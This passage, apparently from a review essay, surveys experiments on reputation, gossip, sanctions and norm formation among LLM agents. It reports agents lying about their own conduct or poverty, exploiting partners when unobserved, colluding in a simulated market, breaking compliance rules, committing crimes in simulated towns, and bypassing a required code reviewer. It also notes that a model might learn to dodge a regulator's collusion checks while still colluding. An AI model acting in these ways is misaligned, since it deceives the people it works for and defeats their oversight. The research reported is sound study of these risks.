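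A designer therefore cannot choose the best judge without knowing how opinions will be shared. A model that works well as the single rater for a marketplace could ruin cooperation if every trader ran its own copy and the copies saw different evidence. Asking the model to promote cooperation doesn't solve this. When Pires and colleagues told four models to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which suits private opinions but is well short of the best rule for public ones.

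Gossip can turn private opinions into public ones. In the simulation, players gossiped by copying one another's opinions, and each exchange reduced their disagreement. After as many exchanges as there were players, about 37% of the original disagreement remained.

These results concern how language models judge behaviour. The simulated players followed three fixed strategies, so the simulation cannot predict whether a model that approves of helping would itself help.

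### Reputation over generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which groups of 12 language model agents played 12 rounds of a donation game. Donors could give any share of their resources, and recipients received double the amount given. No pair met twice, and the agents did not know when the game would end. A donor saw what the recipient had last given, what the agent who received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After the game, the richer half of the agents survived into the next generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations.

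Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew more generous over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents became less generous. Cooperation took off in only three of Claude's five runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54% of their resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may end up in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold, but Wei and colleagues found similar tipping points in theory. Under some of their rules, players with bad reputations can improve them only by meeting players with good ones, which rarely happens once most players have bad reputations.

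Vallinder and Hughes also let donors give up some of their own resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Average wealth rose among Claude agents, fell sharply among Gemini agents and barely changed among GPT-4o agents. Gemini agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters, and Claude agents in 0.06%. The threat of punishment alone may have helped Claude agents, but their results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be due to chance.

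The models may have diverged because generous Claude agents prospered when others rewarded them, or because Claude writes more generous strategies whenever it revises old ones. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out the second explanation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a later experiment on selection among agents, therefore adds a condition without selection, where any change must come from the rewriting.

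### Gossip among selfish agents

Since then, researchers have found that reputation can work with newer models, but its form matters. The records in *CoopEval* did less for cooperation than repeated play did. Zhu and colleagues had more success with gossip. They told agents to maximise their own long-term payoff and had them play the donation game with no central record. After each round, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. The game had no announced end, although each agent made only four decisions as a donor.

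This table shows how often donors helped with and without gossip:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Six of the eight models never helped without gossip and usually helped with it. As in *CoopEval*, the instruction to pursue their own payoff may explain why they never helped without gossip, but not why gossip made a difference. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are rough because their five runs differed widely.

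When agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as the theory predicts for selfish players, though some chat models kept helping. Cooperation also tended to fall when the instructions gave future payoffs less weight, especially among reasoning models. So even if one of these reasoning models helped every time under gossip, its owner would have little reason to expect it to help in other settings.

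Gossip also worked less well when the messages contained less information. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a single digit, 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which digit meant approval. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. This supports the idea that an agreed standard for what counts as bad behaviour would have made the records in *CoopEval* more useful, although the two experiments used different games and mostly different models.

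### When records become private, false, short or resettable

An agent that cooperates to protect its reputation may behave differently on a marketplace that keeps worse records. Researchers have tested some changes of this kind on language models, but they generally compared fresh agents under each condition. They did not move an agent to a new market with its memories of the old one.

Jung and colleagues found that small models cooperated more when told that their choice would go on record, but the partner's reputation had a far larger effect. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with highly rated partners than with poorly rated ones, and ordinary models 37 points more. When choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the top score than against those just below it. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit the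 most trustworthy partners when nobody will know.

An agent can respond to a change in a reputation system only if it learns of the change. If a marketplace stopped keeping records without telling its agents, they might go on cooperating for some time.

Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers because the ordinary agents checked gossip against their own experience and stopped helping those that repeatedly refused to help. When agents could report on their own conduct, those running on strong reasoning models mostly helped and reported truthfully. Agents running on some weaker models refused to help but claimed they had, which eventually lowered their own payoffs.

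Real reputation records may contain many false ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public system on Ethereum and other blockchains where AI agents register and clients rate them. On Ethereum, 81% of rated agents with a valid registration and a service to offer had feedback that appeared to come from one party using many identities. Among those that also had other feedback, removing the suspect ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. These findings show that the scores are unreliable, but not whether the agents behave worse as a result.

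Vallinder and Hughes cut their three-step record to one step, so that donors saw only the recipient's last gift. Cooperation among Claude agents then increased less, and the small gains among Gemini agents disappeared. Fuller records did not help in *CoopEval*, so more information seems to help only agents that can use it well.

Reputation may also restrain agents less when ratings are delayed. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of GPT-4o buyers and sellers in which ratings could take several rounds to appear. Sellers misrepresented the quality of their goods when only reputation restrained them, and did so less when they could lose a deposit for false claims. The market had other weaknesses besides delay, so these results do not isolate the effect of delay.

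**Resettable records.** An agent that can easily take a new name can escape a bad reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when this is worthwhile. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of business a month for a 10% fee and could steal half of the $1,000. Stealing brings in $500 instead of the $100 fee, a gain of $400. Suppose also that a new name is free but attracts no customers at first, so the agent loses $100 in fees for each month without business. Ignoring other costs, stealing pays if the agent can rebuild its reputation in less than four months.

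Charging $200 for a new name would reduce this to 2 months. But for an agent that handles $10,000 a month, the same charge would reduce it only from 4 months to 3.8. A good reputation gives an agent more to lose, but it also attracts more business, which gives the agent more to steal. An established reputation may at least take longer to rebuild.

The usual defence against agents that change names to escape a bad record is to distrust newcomers until they have proved themselves. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this distrust as an unavoidable social harm when new names are easy to get, since honest newcomers suffer too. But the agents in *CoopEval* favoured partners with no record over partners who had just cooperated. Among agents like these, even one that had behaved well could gain by taking a new name.

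Gatta and colleagues' model is purely theoretical, and the agents in the gossip and generational experiments could not change their names. A direct test would let agents in the gossip game buy a new name, at either a low or a high price, and compare how often they helped at each price.

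## Do sanctions make AI agents cooperate?

Unlike a bad reputation, a sanction takes something away from an agent directly. But imposing sanctions also uses up resources, and agents who want to avoid them may go where nobody can sanction them.

In an experiment published in 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose whether to join a group with sanctions. Gürerk (2007) describes the experiment and several follow-ups in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. In each of 30 rounds, 84 people chose between two groups and then played a public goods game with everyone who had chosen the same group. In one group, a player could spend a token to take three tokens away from another member or to give another member one. In the other group, players could do neither.

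At first, only 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions. They contributed more than the others (12.7 tokens out of 20, compared with 7.3), but punishment was so costly that they earned less. But from the fifth round on, people who contributed heavily under sanctions earned more than people who free-rode without them. By the last round, 93% chose sanctions. They contributed 19.4 tokens on average, and the few people left in the other group contributed nothing.

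A small minority of eleven people started this by joining the sanctioning group in the first round, contributing at least 15 tokens and paying to punish others. Most of those who moved there later began punishing as soon as they arrived, although they would have earned more by leaving it to others. Eventually the threat of punishment was enough to keep people contributing, so they rarely had to punish anyone and spent almost nothing on it.

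In a follow-up, groups whose members could only punish did about as well as groups whose members could both punish and reward. When members could only reward, cooperation started fairly high and then declined. Gürerk suggests that cooperators mostly rewarded one another, which gave free-riders little reason to change.

### The same choice for AI agents

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave AI agents the same choice. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. Each agent started the contribution stage with 20 tokens. If it contributed c tokens to a group of N members, and the group contributed C in total, it ended the stage with 20 − c + 1.6C/N. In a group of seven, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, and so lost about 0.77. Every agent also received 20 tokens for the sanctioning stage and kept what it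 did not spend. If nobody punished, each agent earned 40 tokens a round when everyone free-rode and 52 when everyone contributed everything. The prompts explained the rules but did not give the agents a goal.

| Model | Pattern over time | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Increasingly cooperative | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
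| GPT-4o mini | Increasingly cooperative | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Increasingly cooperative | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Increasingly cooperative | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Unstable | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | No change | 11.1 | 100.0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | No change | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
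| o1-mini | Increasingly defecting | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

The first four models, which do not reason at length before answering, all settled into cooperation. The other five are reasoning models or settings. Agents using o1-mini gradually left the sanctioning group and stopped contributing. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini contributed about the same amount whatever happened, while o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting swung between cooperating and defecting. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting come from one run each, and the rest are averages of five runs.

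In their written reasons, the increasingly cooperative models argued for fostering cooperation in 92% of their contribution decisions, while o1-mini did so in only 28%. Economic reasons appeared at similar rates, in 86% of the cooperative models' decisions and 92% of o1-mini's, which suggests that interest in their own earnings does not explain why the models behaved differently.

The experiment had no version in which sanctions were unavailable to everyone, so we don't know how much the cooperative models would have contributed without them. The results therefore don't establish that sanctions worked on some models and failed on others. When the researchers reduced a penalty's damage from three tokens to one, Llama's average contribution barely changed, from 18.7 to 18.8. This was a single run, but it suggests that Llama did not contribute mainly out of fear of penalties. At its medium setting,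 o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions, yet contributed little more than half its tokens.

The models also used sanctions differently from people. People in Gürerk's experiment imposed 1.66 penalties for every reward, but every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished at all. GPT-4o's agents earned the most, although Llama's contributed more. A penalty destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward moves one token from one agent to another. With o3-mini at its high setting, contributions alone would have brought average earnings to about 47.5 tokens a round, but the agents earned 37, less than if all of them had free-ridden and nobody had punished.

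Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these games between January and March 2025, and newer models may well behave differently. In particular, the contrast between reasoning and other models may no longer hold. The newer models in *CoopEval* were told to maximise their points, and without added rules they defected whether or not they reasoned first.

Two experiments from 2026 compared the public goods game with and without punishment and got conflicting results. In *Bias Cascade*, agents who could punish one another contributed more in the final round in every run, and they kept contributing after the first penalties without further punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. Its agents punished high contributors more, as people did in some of Herrmann and colleagues' cities, but apparently not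 out of revenge. The penalties an agent received in one round barely predicted how much it punished in the next, and where the bias against high contributors was strongest, it was present from the first round.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* gives another reason not to assume that agents will learn from sanctions as people do. Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none matched people's contributions by the end of the game. The later rounds matter because Gürerk's players needed several rounds to discover that sanctions were worth having.

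### Using penalties to stop cooperation

In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms earn more in total if they all limit output, but each can then raise its own profit by producing more.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of two firms that could each make the same two products. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either the same model or different models at the two firms. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could see past prices and market shares, and could collude by each leaving one product to the other. This would leave customers facing something close to two monopolies, so the good outcome here is for the agents to stop cooperating with each other.

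The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no governance. In the second, every prompt contained a ban on colluding, dividing the market and restricting output. The third had public rules and a program that enforced them. When the program detected signs of collusion in the firms' output, it could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

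| Outcome | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (a score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average. The average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both firms used GPT-5 Mini and fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both used Grok-4 Fast, but with 15 runs in each case, much of this could be chance. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models and brought their averages closer together, to between 1.53 and 2.07. The threat of losing their licence plates similarly narrowed the differences between diplomats from different countries.

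Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the penalties around the condition pS ≥ Δπ, under which collusion stops being profitable. Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, and S is the loss from that sanction. If colluding adds $300 a round and leads to a sanction a quarter of the time, the sanction must cost at least $1,200. The written ban warned firms that they might be monitored, but firms that ignored it faced no penalty, so S was zero.

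The threat alone did not stop collusion. The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Most firms apparently tested the rules, or did not realise they were breaking them, and changed their behaviour afterwards.

However, the fines may not explain all of the improvement. Under the enforced rules, firms with a warning or a fine also received advice such as "Diversify across commodities" every round. A run with the same notices but no fines would show how much the advice achieved by itself. The collusion score also uses the same two signs that the program looked for, namely firms that specialise and products that come mostly from one firm. Two firms that each made a little of both products could therefore keep prices high and still score well. Profits fell, which suggests that customers benefited, but the fines themselves caused part of the fall.

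### A fine that reduces compliance

Written rules sometimes work better than this. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. In the prompt, the assistant was asked to watch costs but also told that the law required large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. With no penalty mentioned, ten of the twelve chose a certified supplier every time.

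One likely reason for the contrast with the Cournot market is that the purchasing rule was much easier to apply. An agent can see at once whether a supplier has a certificate, but it may not recognise that a gradual drift towards making one product is an illegal division of the market.

Okamoto and colleagues then also told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%, while five models still complied every time. Similarly, parents at Israeli day-care centres came late more often once there was a fine for it. But the models were told about weak enforcement as well as the fine, and either could have caused the change. The fine only equalled the saving from breaking the rule, so an agent that compared the expected fine with the saving would break the rule even if it thought an audit was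 quite likely.

But cost alone did not determine Gemini's behaviour. In another version, the prompt said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, but that using certified suppliers was "not mandatory". A cost-minimising agent would have complied, but Gemini complied only 18% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B complied every time in both versions. A designer therefore can't be sure that a fine will help at all without testing the model.

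### Sanctions and the persistent offender

*Guardrails Between Agents* tested sanctions in a more open setting, a simulated town modelled on the earlier Emergence World. Its ten agents all ran on the same Grok model. They could work, talk, vote and move around, but also punch, intimidate, steal or set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction.

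The researchers varied how often reports led to proof. In one regime, reports were proved at random, at rates based on Australian police statistics, such as 30% for a punch. In the other, a tamper-proof record proved every report of a real crime. They ran two experiments, with five runs under each regime. In the first, agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. In the second, they could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes.

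One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes, so this table separates Anchor from the other nine:

| Crimes in five runs | No enforcement | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment, Anchor | 152 | 249 | 251 |
| Earlier experiment, other agents | 39 | 18 | 9 |
| Later experiment, Anchor | – | 126 | 107 |
| Later experiment, other agents | – | 28 | 11 |

In the later experiment, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime one hour of simulated time after the sanction. Nearly all of the few sanctions that were not followed by another crime came just before a run ended. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

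In both experiments, the other agents offended less when proof was certain. They had received almost no sanctions themselves, so they were probably responding to what they had seen or read. Their prompts identified the regime they were in, and when proof was certain they read that "a reported crime is always proven". That statement might have had the same effect without the record to support it.

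The researchers attribute the overall fall in crime in the later experiment to these other agents. But Anchor's total fell by 19 crimes and theirs by 17, although Anchor's fall was much smaller as a proportion of its crimes. Runs under identical rules varied so widely that either fall could be due to chance.

The sanctions were also too weak to deter an agent that weighed gains against losses. By the researchers' rough estimate, an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report was proven. If a third of crimes were reported and every report was proven, the expected loss would be about 69 points, which is less than the gain. For the expected loss to exceed the gain, more than 38% of victims or witnesses would have had to come forward. We therefore can't infer from Anchor's persistence how the same agent would respond to a penalty that outweighed the gain.

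A study of one model with one dominant offender provides little evidence about AI agents in general, and the researchers chose Grok because it had been the most violent model in the earlier town. They also had an interest in the outcome, since two of the three designed the protocol behind the tamper-proof record and all three worked on the rules that block actions in other parts of the study. But they registered their hypotheses beforehand and published every run.

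### Why a penalty may not work on an AI agent

A penalty can influence an agent beforehand if the agent knows about it, or afterwards if the agent learns from it. People usually remember the fines they have paid, but an agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can keep repeating the offence. The experiments avoided this problem by giving agents a record of earlier rounds. In the Cournot market, the notice in each prompt listed the fines a firm had paid.

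To change an agent's behaviour, a sanction must also take away something the agent is trying to get. The fines in the Cournot market did this because the firms were instructed to maximise profit, and the fines reduced it. In the simulated town, influence normally determined how much an agent earned from work. When the researchers removed that link in the earlier experiment, crime rose in three pairs of runs and fell in the other three. If agents had been offending to gain influence, making it useless should have reduced crime, so taking it away as a punishment may have had little effect on them.

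Finally, the agent's role may matter more than the penalty. Anchor's profile contained an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it was meant to produce. A harsher sanction might only have given it more to fight about, and its owner could have achieved more by rewriting the profile.

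Okamoto and colleagues found that a manager's request to save money could make a purchasing assistant abandon the rule in its prompt. The fine falls on the company, while the manager gives the assistant its instructions. Where this is the problem, a regulator may do better to penalise the company, which can change the instructions and does care about money.

### Preventing, deterring and changing motives

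An institution can reduce harmful behaviour in three ways. It can make an act impossible, make it costly, or change what the agent wants. All three can produce the same clean record while enforcement lasts, but they differ in what happens when it ends:

| What enforcement did | While it lasts | If it ends and the agent knows | If it ends and nobody tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the act impossible | The agent may keep trying and failing | The act returns at once | The act returns the next time the agent tries |
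| Made the act costly | The agent rarely tries | The act returns at once if it now pays | The act returns once the agent notices that penalties have stopped |
| Changed what the agent wants | The agent rarely tries | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Prevention was the most reliable of the three in the simulated town, but it did not make the agents any less inclined to commit crimes. In the earlier experiment, a program blocked every attempted crime, yet the agents still made 37 attempts in five runs, 36 of them by Anchor. In a further experiment, the agents made 69 attempts in five runs with these checks, and all of them failed. In five other runs, the checks did not apply to Anchor's group, though the agents were still told in their prompts that they did, and Anchor committed 71 crimes.

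An owner who sees only that an agent has never stolen anything cannot tell whether it would have stolen if it could. A log of refused attempts can show that it would have, but an empty log proves little if the agent could predict that any attempt would be refused.

The evidence on what happens to deterrence when sanctions are withdrawn comes mainly from people. In Gürerk's experiment, 71% of those who moved from the group with sanctions to the one without cut their contributions, and 17% went from contributing everything to contributing nothing. These people had chosen to leave, perhaps to free-ride, so abolishing the sanctions might have reduced other people's contributions less. Lefebvre and Stenger removed sanctions from a public goods game, and contributions did not immediately return to their original level.

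Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the rules in force until the end of each run, so their experiment cannot show whether the firms would have gone back to colluding without them. If the fines stopped the collusion, it should return soon after the fines end, because the agents are still told to maximise profit. A delay would not prove that the agents' motives had changed, because they wrote notes to themselves between rounds, and a note such as "specialising leads to fines" could keep a firm competing for some time. An experimenter could end enforcement in half of the runs, delete the notes in some of those, and see which firms returned to collusion.

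Lasting changes in a model's tendencies usually require training. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose using records of warnings, fines and recoveries to train models to behave well without a regulator watching. A model trained this way might learn to avoid the signs of collusion that the regulator checks for, rather than collusion itself. Its record would look the same either way, so someone would have to measure the prices its customers paid to detect the difference.

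## Do AI agents take on the norms of the agents around them?

Anchor first appeared in an earlier set of simulated towns, where crimes were not punished automatically. In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues built five of these towns, each with ten agents, and ran them for up to 15 days. All five had the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources, and only the language models differed. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth mixed three Gemini 3 Flash agents, three Grok 4.1 Fast agents, two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

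As in the later town with sanctions, agents could punch, steal and set fire to buildings, although their instructions described these acts as crimes. Their energy ran down constantly, recharging it cost credits, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a web post by the company that built the towns, gives these totals:

| Town | Crimes | What happened to the ten agents |
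|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died after about 4 days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All survived |

Every town had the same written rules, so the rules cannot explain why one town had no crime and another had hundreds of crimes. This points to the model as a cause, but the totals are a poor way to rank the models. Grok's and Gemini's towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, and Grok's total was lower only because its town ended sooner. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive.

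The Claude agents were not entirely honest either. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the town's ledger and confirmed 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude town, more than in any other. Typically, an agent that still had credits told its neighbours that it had none and would shut down unless someone sent one. The 18 claims came from only a few episodes, because a lie told to five neighbours counted five times. The Claude town also had ten living agents for the whole run, which may have raised its count.

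The crime count covers only successful uses of particular tools, and the prompts gave agents reasons to use them. Every agent needed "influence", which it could gain by publishing or passing laws, but also by punching and intimidating others. In the arson tool's description, arson was an extreme crime, to be used only by a character driven to destruction, revenge or chaos. The models may therefore have differed in how they weighed an invitation to use a tool against a prohibition on using it, as well as in how willing they were to do harm.

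Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same general pattern, but their figures come from one representative run per town, and they make no causal claims about the models. The counts are also inconsistent. The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper attributes 28 fires to one arsonist at one point and 56 at another.

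### The Claude agent that turned to crime

Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but committed some in the mixed town. Emergence AI takes this as a sign that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but only one of the two Claude agents, Kade, broke the law, and its three crimes all came in a single episode. A Gemini agent called Flora had been setting fire to buildings for days. After Flora had burned Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, lived through the same fires without committing a crime, and laid bricks for a monument to the agents who had died.

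Nobody burned Kade's home in the all-Claude town. Kade may have been ready to retaliate all along, but was only provoked in the mixed town. This would be one of Mischel and Shoda's if–then patterns, in which Kade retaliates if provoked. If Kade had learned a norm of theft from its neighbours, we might expect it to steal from agents who had done it no harm, and it never did. A better test would put one scripted arsonist in a town of Claude agents. If the arsonist's victims retaliated there too, they could not have learned to do so from lawless neighbours.

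The difference between the towns could also be partly chance. Kade had one criminal episode in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. At that rate, an agent taking 1,826 actions, as Kade did in the Claude town, would have no episodes about two times in three. Chance is a less likely explanation given that the other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes, although none of them lived alongside an arsonist.

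Which explanation is right matters to an agent's owner because a tester can provoke an agent and see its reaction in an afternoon, but a norm that it picks up slowly from other agents might appear only after weeks among them.

The largest change in the mixed town was a drop in crime by Grok agents. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, where they committed 10 crimes instead of the roughly 105 expected at the old rate. Akkil and colleagues say a "low-violation majority" restrained them, but elsewhere describe the same town's Claude agents as living among a "high-violation majority". Both descriptions have some basis. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 91% of the crimes in the breakdown, so most residents rarely broke the law, but all of them lived in a town where buildings repeatedly burned.

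Grok's improvement has other possible explanations. Crime in the Grok town spread through retaliation. On the first evening, an agent called Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back within a minute, and an hour later Flora threatened and robbed Anchor. With fewer Grok agents, the mixed town may have had fewer such chains. The roles differed too. Grok played all ten characters in its own town but only three in the mixed one, where Gemini played Anchor, whose role calls for physical confrontations. A fair comparison would follow the same three characters in both towns.

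### One free-rider among cooperators

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* provides a more controlled test of how other agents affect an agent's behaviour. Qwen had contributed nothing when playing with silent copies of itself. When one Qwen agent played with four Claude agents, with no manager to punish anyone, the group's cooperation rate was 99.5% over 20 rounds. Even if every refusal was Qwen's, it contributed something in at least 97.5% of rounds.

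The agents in the mixed group could talk to one another, and Qwen agents playing among themselves contributed 62% of the time when they could talk. Communication therefore explains much of the change, and the presence of Claude agents explains most of the rest.

Their influence had limits. In groups with no manager that contained both Qwen and Grok, the other habitual free-rider, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* ran each set-up only five times, with models that are now old, so the limit of one free-rider in five is a rough guide at best.

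The agents were identified to one another only by number, and revealing which model each number stood for changed nothing. Telling them that the other players were human made little difference, so they were evidently responding to what the others did and said. But their instructions were to maximise their own earnings, so Qwen could have behaved well among Claude agents for strategic reasons, without adopting a new norm.

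### How groups of agents form norms

To find out whether agents share a norm, an experimenter has to know what they expect as well as what they do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent which contribution was typical and which was right.

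The agents' answers about the typical contribution converged more than their answers about the right one. When agents could discuss the game, the standard deviation of their answers (on a scale of 0 to 10) fell from 0.85 to 0.10 for the typical contribution and from 1.01 to 0.32 for the right one. Agents then moved their own contributions towards both standards. An agent that gave one token less than it thought right raised its next contribution by an average of 0.21 tokens, compared with 0.17 for an agent that gave one token less than it thought typical.

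These averages combine models that behaved differently. Mistral 7B's choices mostly followed its judgement of what was right, while GPT-4o mini's followed only its estimate of what was typical. Two groups could therefore settle on the same contribution for different reasons. If a few newcomers began to free-ride, we would expect contributions to fall sooner among agents that follow what is typical than among agents that follow what they judge to be right.

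All four models in the study were small. Asking the agents about expectations raised their contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, because each agent saw its earlier answers when making later decisions. Few towns or marketplaces would prompt their agents to think about norms every round.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes two motives for going along with a group. An agent may want to be accepted and avoid conflict, or it may think the others know something it does not. An agent with the second motive should stop conforming once it has better information of its own.

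In a naming game described by Anagnou and Salge, groups of models settle on common names without central coordination, and the group can develop a bias that its members do not show individually. Everyone benefits from using the same name, so nobody has a reason to depart from it. A norm is harder to maintain in a fishery, because each villager gains by taking more than the agreed share.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) puts ten agents in a village beside a lake that holds at most 300 fish. Each agent chooses how hard to fish, and starves if it catches too little. If R fish remain after a day's fishing, the stock grows by rR(1 − R/300) before the next day. Growth is greatest when the lake is half full, at 45 fish a day (4.5 per agent) on a rich lake, where r is 0.6, and 15 (1.5 per agent) on a poor lake,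 where r is 0.2. The agents do not know the formula and have to learn from their own catches and those of others.

Each villager begins with a personal belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". After each round, villagers can revise their beliefs based on how others have fared. Each also proposes a village policy. The villagers then vote, and the winning text appears in everyone's next prompt.

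Gupta and colleagues then removed one or both of these channels and counted the rounds until the fish ran out or a villager starved. Villages with neither channel lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from successful neighbours lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Villages whose agents started out selfish lasted 38 rounds with voting alone. Copying successful neighbours can spread overfishing, because whoever takes the most fish looks the most successful until the lake is empty.

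Villages running on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote different norms for the same rich lake. Both started with a policy of fishing at full effort. By the tenth round, the DeepSeek village had cut effort to 0.6, and it later allowed a cautious rise to 0.65. The GPT-4o village took about 30 rounds to reach 0.6 and then stayed there. Across all the models tested on this lake, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in how long villages lasted, while the share of villagers who started out altruistic accounted for 2%.

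Villagers might follow such a policy because they expect others to, or because its exact words are in their prompts. Deleting the text partway through a run would have shown whether the villagers had internalised the limit, but Gupta and colleagues did not do this.

Explicit standards can also protect agents from the opinions of those around them. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested agents, including GPT-6 and Claude models, as they checked a company's accounts. Auditing standards explicitly rule out a client's opinion as evidence, and the agents almost never moved towards the figure the client's management wanted. They yielded even less when the client offered an inducement. The standards are vaguer about challenges from inside the audit firm, and the models differed in how often they gave way to a partner or colleague. This suggests that an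 agent's surroundings influence it most where its written rules leave room for judgement.

### Favours that bypass the rules

Agents can also undermine a rule by helping one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate programming tasks in a shared collection of files. Each agent could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for changes to the other's. The researchers then made the reviewer unavailable. The agent that owned a file could still make the change its colleague needed, but this bypassed the review. Nobody told the agents to help each other or rewarded them for it.

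Agents did at least one such favour in 58.8% of runs on FavorBench, which uses artificial projects, and in 95% of runs on CooperBench, which uses real ones. About half of the favours on FavorBench were volunteered, meaning that the agent in need had written only to the reviewer, and its colleague saw the message in a shared channel and made the change.

Some favours harmed other people. FavorBench includes tasks in which the obvious change breaks a service belonging to an absent team, although a safer change would work just as well. For example, an agent that needed to show more results on a page might get its colleague to raise the limit for every service from 100 to 1,000, when a separate limit would have affected nobody else. The table shows how often each model did favours, and how often those favours harmed an absent team:

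| Model | Tasks with a favour, FavorBench | Favours that did harm on tasks with this trap | Tasks with a favour, CooperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 70% | 47% |
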